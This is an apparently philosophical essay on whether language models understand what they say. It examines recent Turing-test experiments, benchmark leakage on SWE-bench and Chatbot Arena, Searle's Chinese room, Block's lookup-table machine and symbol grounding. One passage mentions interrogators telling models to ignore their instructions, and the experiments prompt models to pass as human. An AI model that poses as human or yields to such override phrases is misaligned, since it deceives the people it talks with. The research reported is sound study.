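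The interrogator saw the two conversations side by side and had five minutes. Each message could have up to 300 characters, and the machine's replies were briefly delayed so that their speed would not give it away. The participants were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They took turns as interrogators and human witnesses. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

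Some models received a minimal prompt, which told them to convince the interrogator that they were human and supplied recent news and the instructions that human participants had read. Others received a persona prompt, which also told them to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

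They then repeated the experiment with a 15-minute limit and 205 participants from Prolific, who played 396 games. Conversations now had a median of 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human. Random guessing would give about 50%.

| Program and prompt | Time limit | Students | Prolific participants |
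|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 5 minutes | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 5 minutes | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 5 minutes | 28% | 42% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal | 5 minutes | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 5 minutes | 17% | 25% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-5, persona | 15 minutes | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 15 minutes | not tested | 56% |
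| ELIZA | 15 minutes | not tested | 17% |

The interrogators picked the right witness in most games against ELIZA, so they could detect a weak program. This suggests that a figure near 50% doesn't simply mean they weren't trying. Against GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt, they did significantly worse than chance. GPT-5's result in the longer test is less dramatic. It won 89 of 150 games, which puts its true win rate between about 51% and 67% with 95% confidence, if we treat the games as independent.

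Jones and Bergen explain that a machine can be more convincing than a real person because interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and AI systems behave, and real people do not always fit that idea. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. If accuracy in dialogue means matching human expectations, as Landgrebe and Smith proposed, GPT-4.5 was more accurate in five-minute conversations than the people it competed with.

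The persona prompt made a large difference, and critics may feel that the models deserve less credit as a result. Jones and Bergen answer that every program needs some instructions, and that without any prompt a model would admit to being an AI. This seems right, since the prompt contains no replies to the interrogator's questions. Landgrebe and Smith themselves said that a machine would need background information, much as an undercover agent needs a cover story, but they did not think biographical knowledge would keep a dialogue system from failing.

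The persona may still have made the task easier. An introverted teenager can give short, vague answers without seeming suspicious, and Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have done equally well if told to play the same part.

The interrogators' questions also matter. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a known trick, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions. Few did so, and those who did may have been better interrogators anyway. Still, a model that passes with ordinary interrogators might not pass with people who have practised telling models from humans, just as KataGo lost to amateurs who knew its weakness. Jones and Bergen recommend testing experts, paying interrogators for correct answers and letting them practise with feedback.

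### Longer games in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish judges to identify a model more reliably than American judges had, because models learn mostly from text in other languages and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from written Finnish. In May 2026, 36 participants each questioned a person and ChatGPT 5.2 in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes.

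They scored the judges with an identification ratio, which counts the least confident verdicts as undecided:

(correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided).

The ratio is 1 if every judge is right and 0 if there are as many right verdicts as wrong ones. At the end of the games, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, so the ratio was (17 − 16)/36, or about 0.03. The judges also gave a verdict after every question, and the overall ratio for those verdicts was −0.02.

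Segersven and Henttonen defined a pass in advance as a result that does not differ significantly from chance. With only 36 games, that is an easy standard for a machine to meet. The final verdicts are compatible with a true ratio from about −0.30 to 0.36, and at 0.36 judges who never abstained would be right 68% of the time. The verdicts on single questions narrow the range to about −0.21 to 0.15. So the judges may have had some ability to spot the machine, though probably not much.

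The judges relied heavily on a misleading cue. In 58 of the 178 exchanges, they judged by language, and took slang, colloquial forms or a missing comma as signs of a human. For these exchanges, the number of right verdicts minus wrong ones, divided by the total, was −0.35. In the other 120, they judged by such things as personal memories or the known habits of language models, and gave 16 more right verdicts than wrong ones, a ratio of about 0.13. The machine therefore succeeded partly because the judges held an outdated belief that machines write formally. People may drop this belief as they get used to the models, so a pass in 2026 does not guarantee a pass later.

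The experiment weakens one doubt about the American results. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. Segersven and Henttonen gave ChatGPT the description of the game that the participants had read and asked it to write the role prompt. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. So at least one newer model could write most of its own role prompt, although the researchers still had to ask it to.

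A similar test among rock climbers had a different result. According to Segersven and Henttonen, the model got the slang and facts of climbing right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. How well a model passes as a member of a group evidently depends on the group and on what its members ask.

### Speaking, taking the initiative and getting things done

Landgrebe and Smith's criteria call for conversations of any length in which the machine takes initiative, speaks and sees, so a 15-minute typed chat does not meet them.

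Many conversations are much longer than the ones in these experiments. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, interrogators who took longer were more accurate against LLaMa, which suggests that time helps. With Prolific participants, LLaMa succeeded 56% of the time in the 15-minute test and 65% in the five-minute games, a difference that could be due to chance. The Finnish games lasted longer but contained only about five questions on average, so they provide little evidence about whether a model stays coherent over hundreds of turns.

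The Finnish games also consisted entirely of questions and answers, the format that Landgrebe and Smith rule out as too passive. The American format let witnesses ask questions back, but the interrogator always wrote first. Neither test shows whether a model would raise a new subject or leave someone alone at the right moment.

In 2025, language models still usually failed to pass as human in spoken conversation. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 people talking with nine voice systems, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Listeners judged the second speaker to be human in 7% to 31% of these recordings, depending on the system. When the second speaker was a real person, they did so in 87% of English recordings and 70% of Chinese ones.

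These results are more striking because Li and colleagues removed several cues that would have helped the listeners. They discarded recordings in which the system said it was an AI, evened out the pauses, and left out many human conversations in which people interrupted each other. The systems were recognizable mostly by their sound, because they put too little stress on important words, rarely hesitated or said "um", and expressed emotion poorly.

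The raters scored the systems close to humans for logical coherence and for remembering what had been said. If meaning were the main difficulty, as Landgrebe and Smith believe, one would expect lower scores on both. But the recordings typically lasted only 20 to 60 seconds, which is not a demanding test of memory. Developers have since released newer voice systems, which may sound more natural.

Passing as human may be harder for a model in a group than with a single partner. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people and models took part in timed group discussions, and the people could identify many of the other humans and detect the machines. The models' messages were on average more than three times as long as the people's, an obvious clue that Segersven and Henttonen removed with an instruction about length. The models had no special training for the task, and at least one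 of them was small, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what the best systems could do.

A more basic problem is that passing for human differs from conversing well. In Jones and Bergen's test, one of the more reliable signs of a human was that the witness did not know something. A machine can therefore fail by giving a correct answer, and it may have to withhold such answers to pass, though someone who wants directions to Abbeville would rather have them. A machine might also pass by being pleasantly vague, which would not help that person get there.

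The interrogators were also trying to find out who was human, which is an unusual aim for a conversation. Landgrebe and Smith's examples include a robot police officer at an accident and a speaker who wants to heal a breach. In such cases, the important thing is the outcome. A Turing test doesn't measure that, or how often the human had to rephrase something or check an answer. The test result is good evidence against the prediction that most people would quickly notice the machine, but it does not show that people can pursue their aims without making a special effort to accommodate the machine.

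### Leaked, flawed and optimised benchmarks

People who think that models have acquired general abilities usually cite benchmark scores. Landgrebe and Smith replied in October 2026 that these scores are much weaker evidence than they seem, because test questions leak into the training data, many tests are badly made, and developers optimise their models for the tests.

The main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 problems from real open-source software projects. A model has to fix each problem, and the project's own tests check the result. Leading models scored nearly 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked for quality. In February 2026, OpenAI said it would stop reporting results on this subset. Its evaluators examined 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions.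 They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions without searching for them.

Landgrebe and Smith treat both findings as reasons to distrust high scores, but while memorised solutions raise a model's score, tests that reject correct work lower it. About 82 of the 500 problems in the subset were flawed. If no honest solution could pass any of them, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and a model that scored much higher would probably have memorised something. The flaws are a good reason to stop using the benchmark to rank the best models, but not to think that a model scoring 80% cannot program.

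The amount of leakage matters too. Suppose a share *c* of the problems has leaked and the model solves all of those, while it solves a share *a* of the rest. Its score is then

*s* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*.

Landgrebe and Smith report that leading models solved roughly 23% of SWE-bench Pro, which its makers designed to limit leakage, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. For leakage alone to raise a true 23% to 70%, *c* would have to be (0.70 − 0.23)/(1 − 0.23), or about 61%. OpenAI found that models had memorised some solutions, but this does not show leakage on that scale. Landgrebe and Smith rightly add that SWE-bench Pro has longer and harder tasks, which explains part of the gap. The 23% also dates from the benchmark's release in 2025, so it does not show what models can do in late 2026.

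Landgrebe and Smith also say that code written by models has high error rates and too often leads to outages, and they mention outages at Amazon in March 2026. But code written by people causes outages as well, and a list of failures does not give an error rate to compare with that of human programmers. In a footnote, Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models are very effective and efficient in software engineering if someone carefully reviews their output. This concedes a good deal about the models' usefulness, though a model that needs constant review has not equalled a programmer who can work without it.

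Leakage is a more general problem for multiple-choice tests of knowledge. Landgrebe and Smith cite Deng and colleagues (2024), who hid one wrong option in such questions and found that some commercial models could guess it. Knowing the subject would hardly help a model guess which wrong answer the test writer had chosen, so the models had probably seen the questions. Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies of leakage and concluded that no method detects it reliably in all circumstances. Outsiders can therefore seldom be sure that high scores are genuine.

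Public leaderboards avoid fixed questions. On Chatbot Arena, users enter their own prompts and choose between the replies of two anonymous models. Landgrebe and Smith report that some developers privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. The paper they list as the source is about human cognition, but the findings appear to come from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues. If a developer tests ten equally good versions, and chance shifts each rating with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 15 points too high.

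These are all cases of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once governments used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar form, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A score is useful as long as it correlates with the ability one cares about, and optimising for the score can weaken that correlation.

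Leaked answers cannot explain the Turing test results, because the interrogators made up their messages as they went along. Jones and Bergen chose their persona prompt after trying five prompts and seven models, which is a mild form of optimising for the test. But they measured its success in new games, so a lucky result in the first round could not inflate the later figures. The results are therefore fair estimates for the best setup they found, and a carelessly chosen prompt would do worse.

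Landgrebe and Smith are not always careful about what the evidence of contamination shows. They write that it does not show every high score to be contaminated, but shortly afterwards they attribute good benchmark performance in general to training data that contain much of the test data, a claim the evidence does not support. They are more careful in their conclusion, where they say it would be a mistake to think that flawed benchmarks vindicate their impossibility thesis. They also acknowledge that models keep making measurable, if more modest, progress on tests that resist contamination.

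Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail better tests, in which the data are new, constantly renewed and resistant to optimisation. Their reason is that machines cannot handle token sequences absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is false, because almost all the conversations in the Turing tests were new sequences and the models handled them. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean new kinds of situation, in which case they need to say beforehand what counts as a new kind. Otherwise they can dismiss any success by saying that the situation was not really new.

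In the same discussion, they also say they are confident that nobody can design tests that detect reliability under changing conditions without the tests themselves becoming targets of optimisation. If so, the tests they expect to prove them right cannot exist either. They would do better to accept that such tests are possible and say which results would change their minds.

### Where the performance claim holds

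The performance claim now holds for passing as a person in a short typed conversation with an untrained judge, a task Landgrebe and Smith thought was out of reach. GPT-4.5 surpassed the people it competed with, and GPT-5 did at least as well as people in 15-minute conversations. There is weaker evidence that the claim also holds in Finnish. All these models were given a role to play, and the result does not extend to models told only to seem human.

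It fails for spoken conversation, at least for the systems that Li and colleagues tested, and for the group discussions in which models wrote much more than people. In both cases, the models failed to sound or write like humans. This does not show that they could not do what their partners needed, since a good conversation partner may still have an obviously artificial voice.

The software scores show that models can fix many real problems, even allowing for a good deal of leakage, but not that they are as good as programmers. People had already fixed these problems, and the benchmark doesn't measure how many of them another programmer would fix under the same conditions.

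These experiments don't measure the kind of conversation that Landgrebe and Smith care about most, in which the machine can see its partner and take the initiative, the exchange may go on for weeks, and something depends on the outcome. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people with a real problem to a human or a machine, without asking them to guess which it was, and comparing how many solved the problem and how much effort it took.

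## Whether behaviour can prove understanding: the Turing test, the Chinese room and the lookup table

A machine that did as well as people in an experiment like that might still understand nothing its partners told it. Turing thought we should judge machines by their conversation, much as we judge each other. Searle and the philosopher Ned Block each described a system that converses perfectly but, they claimed, does not understand what it is saying.

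### Turing's replacement for "Can machines think?"

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with a question about a game. A man and a woman in another room answer typed questions from an interrogator, who is trying to tell which is which. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing asked whether interrogators would decide wrongly as often if a machine took the man's part. He chose not to start from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" because that would mean settling the question with something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd.

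Turing did not think that a machine has to pass the test in order to think. A man pretending to be a machine would do badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but fail the test because it is so unlike human thinking. He called this a very strong objection to the test, but it doesn't affect a machine that passes.

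Turing predicted that within about fifty years, an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. Language models have since easily passed that threshold, but it is low enough that even ELIZA came close to it with the participants Jones and Bergen recruited through Prolific.

Turing also answered the objection that only inner experience counts. Professor Jefferson had said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols". Turing replied that, taken to its extreme, this view means one can be sure a machine thinks only by being the machine. By the same standard, nobody can be sure that anyone else thinks. Instead of arguing about this endlessly, people politely assume that everyone does. Turing accepted that there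 is something mysterious about consciousness, but he did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question.

He added that examiners already play a version of his game in oral examinations, to find out whether a student understands something or has only learnt to parrot it. Turing imagined examining a machine about a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner suggests a spring day instead, and the machine replies that this wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests a winter's day, which would scan, but the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison. The machine answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that gave such answers "an easy contrivance". He thought the phrase better suited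 a device that plays a recording of somebody reading a sonnet.

Turing's choice between solipsism and his test leaves out a reasonable position. Besides hearing other people talk, we know that they have brains like ours and learnt to speak much as we did. Someone can rely on this evidence for people and, since a machine lacks it, ask for more than conversation from the machine. Turing's argument from the oral examination is better. If a machine does well in a searching examination, anyone who doubts that it understands should be able to explain how it could have succeeded without understanding, as Searle and Block each try to do.

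### The Chinese room, step by step

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) argues against what he called strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and that its program explains how people understand them. His example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burnt to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Schank's program could answer questions about details missing from the story, such as whether the man ate the hamburger, because it contained a description of what usually happens in restaurants.

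Searle imagines doing the computer's job himself. He sits in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English for which symbols to hand out in response to which others. He identifies the symbols by shape alone. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he hands out answers, but he doesn't know this. His answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, and he understands those.

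His argument can be set out like this:

1. A program consists of operations that depend only on the form of symbols.
2. If running a certain program were enough for understanding Chinese, then whoever ran it would understand Chinese.
3. The man in the room can run any program by following its rules.
4. He would not understand Chinese as a result, however good his answers were.
5. Therefore running a program is not enough for understanding Chinese.
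6. A computer that runs the program has nothing relevant that the man lacks.
7. Therefore the computer does not understand Chinese either.

Searle says that such symbol manipulations have "only a syntax but no semantics", and that any meaning the symbols have is in the minds of the people who write or use the program. He still accepts that machines can think, because he counts brains as machines. He allows that an artificial machine could think too if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

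Steps 1 to 5 concern what a program can do by itself, while the absence claim also needs steps 6 and 7. The argument is meant to cover every program, including language models. Their rulebook would be a very long list of numbers with instructions for multiplying and adding them, and unlike Schank's, it would contain nothing about restaurants. Suppose a large model has 10¹² parameters and uses each of them in one multiplication and one addition per token. A man doing one operation a second would need more than 60,000 years to produce a single token.

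Philosophy Now's *Arguing with the Chinese Room* objects that the man could never answer nearly as fast as a native speaker, and that speed matters in a Turing test. Searle can answer that speed is irrelevant to his argument, because the man would not understand Chinese however fast he worked. That seems right about the man, but it is much less obvious that we can trust our intuitions about everything else involved in 60,000 years of arithmetic.

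### The systems reply

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of the system that runs the program. The whole system, which also includes the rulebook, the paper and the stored symbols, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The entire system would then be inside him, so if he did not understand Chinese, nothing in the system could.

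This inference is invalid. Suppose a man memorises a chess program written as rules about numbers, and carries it out in his head. He does not know the rules of chess or even that he is playing. Yet the process he carries out selects good chess moves and takes account of threats he knows nothing about. So a process inside a person can do something the person has no idea how to do. The two sides disagree about whether it can also understand something the person doesn't.

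Searle also compares two processes in the man. He says that the one that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the one that handles Chinese knows only that one squiggle follows another. But this describes the Chinese process as it seems to the man. Searle accuses the systems reply of begging the question, since its only reason for thinking that the system understands is that it gives good answers. That is a fair complaint, but Searle's only reason for thinking that the system doesn't understand is that the man doesn't understand Chinese.

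Searle also argues that the systems reply would force us to say that stomachs understand, because a stomach processes inputs and can be described as running programs. Defenders of the reply do not have to accept this, since the system in the room answers questions about stories and no stomach does anything comparable. The reply blocks the inference that the system does not understand Chinese because the man does not, but it does not show that the system understands.

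Block is also unconvinced by Searle on this point, though he shares some of Searle's doubts about machines. In a note to his paper, he maintains that some systems in which a person shuffles symbols would be intelligent. He thinks this depends on whether the causal relations among the system's states mirror those among our mental states.

### Robots and simulated brains

The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot that sees through a television camera, walks about and hammers nails. Searle points out that this already abandons strong AI, because it adds causal relations with the world to the program. He then imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and still understands no Chinese.

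Searle is right about strong AI. His claim that the robot understands nothing is weaker, because it again depends on the ignorance of the man inside. Even if a program alone is not enough for understanding, a program with the right connections to the world might be. The thought experiment does not settle what those connections would have to be, which is the problem of grounding.

According to the brain-simulator reply, a program that reproduced every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who understands the story would understand it too. Searle responds by replacing the computer with water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The man opens and closes valves according to his rulebook until the right answer comes out. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation copies only the formal pattern of the firings and not the brain's power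 to cause understanding.

Searle does not identify the physical properties that give the brain its power to produce understanding. He says that whether other materials might have this power is an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis is possible without chlorophyll. But chemists can measure whether a substance photosynthesises, whereas no conversation could reveal which properties matter for understanding, because the simulated brain gives the same answers as the real one.

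The exchange depends partly on what a simulation leaves out. A simulated storm does not make anyone wet, but a simulated calculator really adds. Searle is right about the pipes if understanding is like rain, and wrong if it is like addition. The thought experiment makes the first possibility vivid but provides no argument against the second. *AI prediction case study 3* suggests that philosophers accept or reject different parts of Searle's paper depending on how far they share his intuitions. One of its authors thinks that humans may be purely syntactic beings, whose mental symbols evolution has matched to things in the world. If so, people mean something by their symbols even though they only manipulate them, and the same may be true of some machines.

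Searle agrees that if a robot behaved just like a person over a large range of situations, and we knew nothing more about it, it would be rational to suppose that it had a mind. But he thinks we should give up this supposition when we learn that a formal program accounts for the robot's behaviour. That would be right if the Chinese room had already shown that programs cannot produce understanding, but anyone who accepts the systems reply will see no reason to give up the supposition.

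### Block's machine

Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out in 1956 that a big enough table of stored replies could pass Turing's test. Block built an argument about intelligence around such a table in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). By intelligence he meant having thought or reason. Something without thoughts presumably understands nothing, so the argument applies to understanding as well.

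Block began by making the test harder, because human judges are easy to fool. ELIZA had shown this with about 200 lines of code. Its inventor was Joseph Weizenbaum, whose secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block's stricter standard needs no judge. A system meets it if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including those nobody happens to make.

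His machine meets this standard for conversations of up to an hour. People can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. A team of programmers goes through them all and keeps those in which one party's contributions make sense. To make the replies consistent, they might write what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When the user types a sentence, A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the user then types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

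This machine is like Turing's recording of a sonnet, but with enough recordings to give a sensible answer to whatever the examiner asks. Yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Spectators who don't know how he does it may take him for a genius.

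Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. He rules out only processing that is too elementary, such as searching a list, and doesn't require a system to work as people do. If we met Martians who wrote for our journals and made films that we enjoyed, it would be chauvinistic to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently. Nor does his objection depend on somebody else having thought of the replies. If the tape had come into existence by a cosmic accident, the machine would be just as unintelligent, because it would still only be searching a list.

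Block's machine is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that understanding consists in ability across varied cases. Unlike the LOOK-UP program's table of falling distances, its table has no gaps, so no further question within the hour will expose it. One could object that a real test should have no time limit, but Block replies that people could not pass a 500-year test either. His machine is also a better counterexample than the Chinese room, because the systems reply is less plausible when applied to it. The room may contain a rich process that the man does not understand, but the machine only searches a table of stored sentences.

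### Why a language model is not a lookup table

Block discusses the objection that his machine would be far too big. By his deliberately rough estimate, there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains perhaps 100 sentences, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, many more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible for his argument to work.

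A language model, by contrast, has to fit on real computers. Suppose it has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-2's. The number of strings of 100 tokens is

50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰,

and 100 tokens is only a paragraph. Against this, a large model has roughly 10¹² parameters. Even if each parameter could hold a whole string, which it cannot because it is a single number, the model could store only one string in every 10⁴⁵⁸.

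Most of these strings are gibberish, but a table that left them out would still be too large. Suppose, very conservatively, that only two tokens could sensibly come next at each point. That leaves 2¹⁰⁰ strings, or about 10³⁰. Block also describes a smaller version of his machine, which stores a single reply to each thing the user might say. If the user contributes half of the 100 tokens, this version has to cover 2⁵⁰ possibilities.

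| What the table has to cover | Entries |
|---|---|
| Every string of 100 tokens | 10⁴⁷⁰ |
| Only strings with two sensible choices at each token | 10³⁰ |
| The same, with one stored reply to each thing the user says | 10¹⁵ |
| For comparison, parameters in a large model | 10¹² |

The last version still needs about a thousand entries for every parameter, and a conversation twice as long would need 10³⁰ entries. A language model may well have memorised many passages, but it cannot be holding open-ended conversations by looking up replies.

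A language model's size alone does not show that it generalises, since a network with random parameters is not a lookup table either. The conclusion also depends on how well the model performs. In the Turing tests, models gave acceptable replies to messages that the interrogators improvised. No table of feasible size could have contained most of those exchanges, so the models must have produced their replies from patterns that new conversations share with old ones.

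A program can generalise in this way without understanding, as ELIZA does. If someone types "You don't agree with me", ELIZA swaps the pronouns and asks why they think it doesn't agree with them. The same rule works for countless sentences that Weizenbaum never saw, and hardly anyone thinks ELIZA understands them. A language model has far more ways of handling new sentences, but the calculation doesn't show whether these resemble ELIZA's pronoun swap or involve some grasp of what the sentences are about. The calculation also doesn't affect Searle's argument, because he never supposed that the man's rules were a list of answers.

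### Logical and practical requirement

An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* observes that in our experience, playing chess and carrying on a conversation require understanding. This is close to the requirement claim. But until recently, everyone we could have a conversation with was human, so we could not tell from experience whether conversation requires understanding or only occurs alongside it.

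If the requirement claim means that performance without understanding is logically impossible, one possible counterexample refutes it. Searle and Block each describe a system that is meant to converse perfectly without understanding. Whether Searle's Chinese room is such a system depends on his answer to the systems reply, which is disputed. Block's machine is a much clearer case, and it is enough to refute this version of the claim.

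Listing every possible situation in advance does not disqualify the machine as a counterexample. An open-ended task is one whose situations nobody can list, and nobody could actually compile the machine's list. If a list that exists only in principle were enough to make a task closed, an hour of typed conversation would not be open-ended, and the requirement claim would not apply to it.

Landgrebe and Smith describe the Chinese room as an argument that machines cannot emulate consciousness, although Searle's paper is mainly about understanding. They go further than Searle by claiming that machines cannot achieve the performance his thought experiment assumes, so they cannot use it as evidence for their view. Searle can accept everything they say about what engineers can build, because he asks only what would follow if someone built a machine that performed that well.

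Block's table also creates a difficulty for Landgrebe and Smith's claim that there can be no mathematical model of dialogue, because the table is such a model for typed conversations of limited length. It assigns a sensible reply to every possible input, and it exists as a mathematical object even though nobody could write it down. Landgrebe and Smith could point out that real dialogue includes voices and gestures, but Block answers a similar objection by arguing that one could digitise everything that reaches the senses finely enough to make no difference to behaviour. So the obstacle must be that nobody can find a function from inputs to good replies in a form small enough to run, rather than that no such function exists. This fits Landgrebe and Smith's more recent and more careful statement that the models are unobtainable in practice.

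The requirement claim can retreat to practice in the same way. Perhaps understanding is not logically necessary for good conversation, but no machine of feasible size can do without it. The argument for this version goes as follows:

1. A machine that equals people in open-ended conversation must respond well to far more situations than it can store.
2. It must therefore produce its replies from something much more compact than a list.
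3. Which replies are good depends on what the conversation is about, and not only on which words tend to occur together.
4. The only feasible way to meet these demands is an internal model of the things people talk about.
5. Using such a model to produce good replies is a form of understanding.
6. Therefore any machine of feasible size that equals people in open-ended conversation has some understanding.

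Dennett made a related proposal in comments on an early version of Block's paper, which was to count a system as intelligent if it responds sensibly and avoids an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the work. Block replied that this gives up the idea that behaviour alone matters, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. Block's reply is no objection to the practical version of the requirement claim, which does not say that understanding is only a matter of behaviour.

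The fourth step is the most doubtful, and the best objection to it draws on Block's own remarks. He notes that a machine only has to postpone the explosion for as long as the task lasts. It also doesn't have to converse perfectly to equal people, who misread sentences, get bored and reply with whatever comes to mind. He suggests that a fairly small set of stored conversations, combined with a bag of tricks like ELIZA's, might do as well as most people in a Turing test. A language model could be a huge bag of tricks, with billions of shallow rules that work in most conversations. KataGo's losses to the ring trick suggest that this is a real possibility.

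Suppose, as a rough estimate, that people talk about 10,000 facts and can ask 1,000 kinds of question about each. A machine with a separate trick for every combination would need 10 million tricks, whereas one that stored each fact once and had a general method for each kind of question would need only 11,000 components. But 10 million tricks would still fit easily into a language model with 10¹² parameters, so for questions about single facts, limited size does not force a machine to have anything like an internal model.

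When questions combine facts, a machine can no longer store a separate trick for each one. There are more than 10¹¹ ways to choose three facts out of 10,000, so with 1,000 kinds of question it would need more than 10¹⁴ tricks. To answer such questions well, it has to store information about otters, salmon and smelt in a form that it can combine in new ways, which is at least the beginning of an internal model. The practical requirement is therefore most plausible for tasks that keep combining things in new ways, and least plausible for small talk, which made up most of the games in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests.

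Even there, the argument leaves open how accurate the model has to be, and a machine could use a model for some subjects and tricks for others. To find out which it is using, one has to look inside it or find cases where the tricks fail. The fifth step also depends on what "understanding" means. It is true on the internal-model account, but someone who thinks understanding involves conscious experience will reject it, because the argument does not show that a machine that keeps track of otters has any experiences.

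## Whether a system trained on text can mean anything

A machine might combine what people have written about otters in new ways, answer questions about them correctly, and still not mean otters when it prints the word "otter". Two arguments support this conclusion, and people often confuse them. The *argument from form* is that no system could learn what words mean from text alone, because text consists only of marks in a certain order. The *argument from intention* is that words mean something only if somebody intends something by them, and language models intend nothing. Giving a model a camera might answer the argument from form, but it would not answer the argument from intention unless the model also acquired intentions.

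### The dictionary, the octopus and the parrot

Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in a 1990 paper. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every entry explains unfamiliar symbols with other unfamiliar symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad proposed connecting some words directly to things through the ability to recognise those things with the senses. Other words can then get their meaning from descriptions. A child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from "a horse with stripes", and will recognise a zebra when she sees one.

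In *Language writ large*, Harnad (2025) says that ChatGPT does not understand, but that nobody knows how it does so well without understanding. Its words have no direct connection to things, and a description is useless unless some of the words in it have such a connection. The problem affects only content words such as "cat", which he says make up at least 95% of the vocabulary. A word like "if" refers to nothing. It has only a use, which formal rules can describe, so a model can presumably learn it from text.

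Harnad disagrees with Searle about robots. Searle imagined himself inside a robot, doing its computer's work without understanding anything. Harnad answers that Searle could run a chatbot's program himself, but running a robot's program would not make him the robot, because seeing and moving are more than computation. So the thought experiment counts only against systems that do nothing but exchange text. Harnad holds that a robot with all our abilities to perceive and act would have grounded words, but that this would not explain why understanding feels like something.

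In 2020, Bender and Koller applied the argument from form to language models, using a story about an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, but it has never seen the islands. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. Its small talk is convincing. But when a bear attacks the islander and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it does not know what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller conclude that training on form alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning", where meaning is the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to convey.

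The story supports two claims, that the octopus doesn't know what the messages are about and that the islander will find this out. Either could be true without the other. Whether she finds out depends on how much the octopus has overheard. An octopus that has listened only to two people chatting may never have heard about bears, but one that has listened to the contents of several large libraries has heard plenty of advice about them and can pass some of it on. Language models are in the second position, so a model's good advice about bears is no evidence against the claim that it doesn't know what a bear is.

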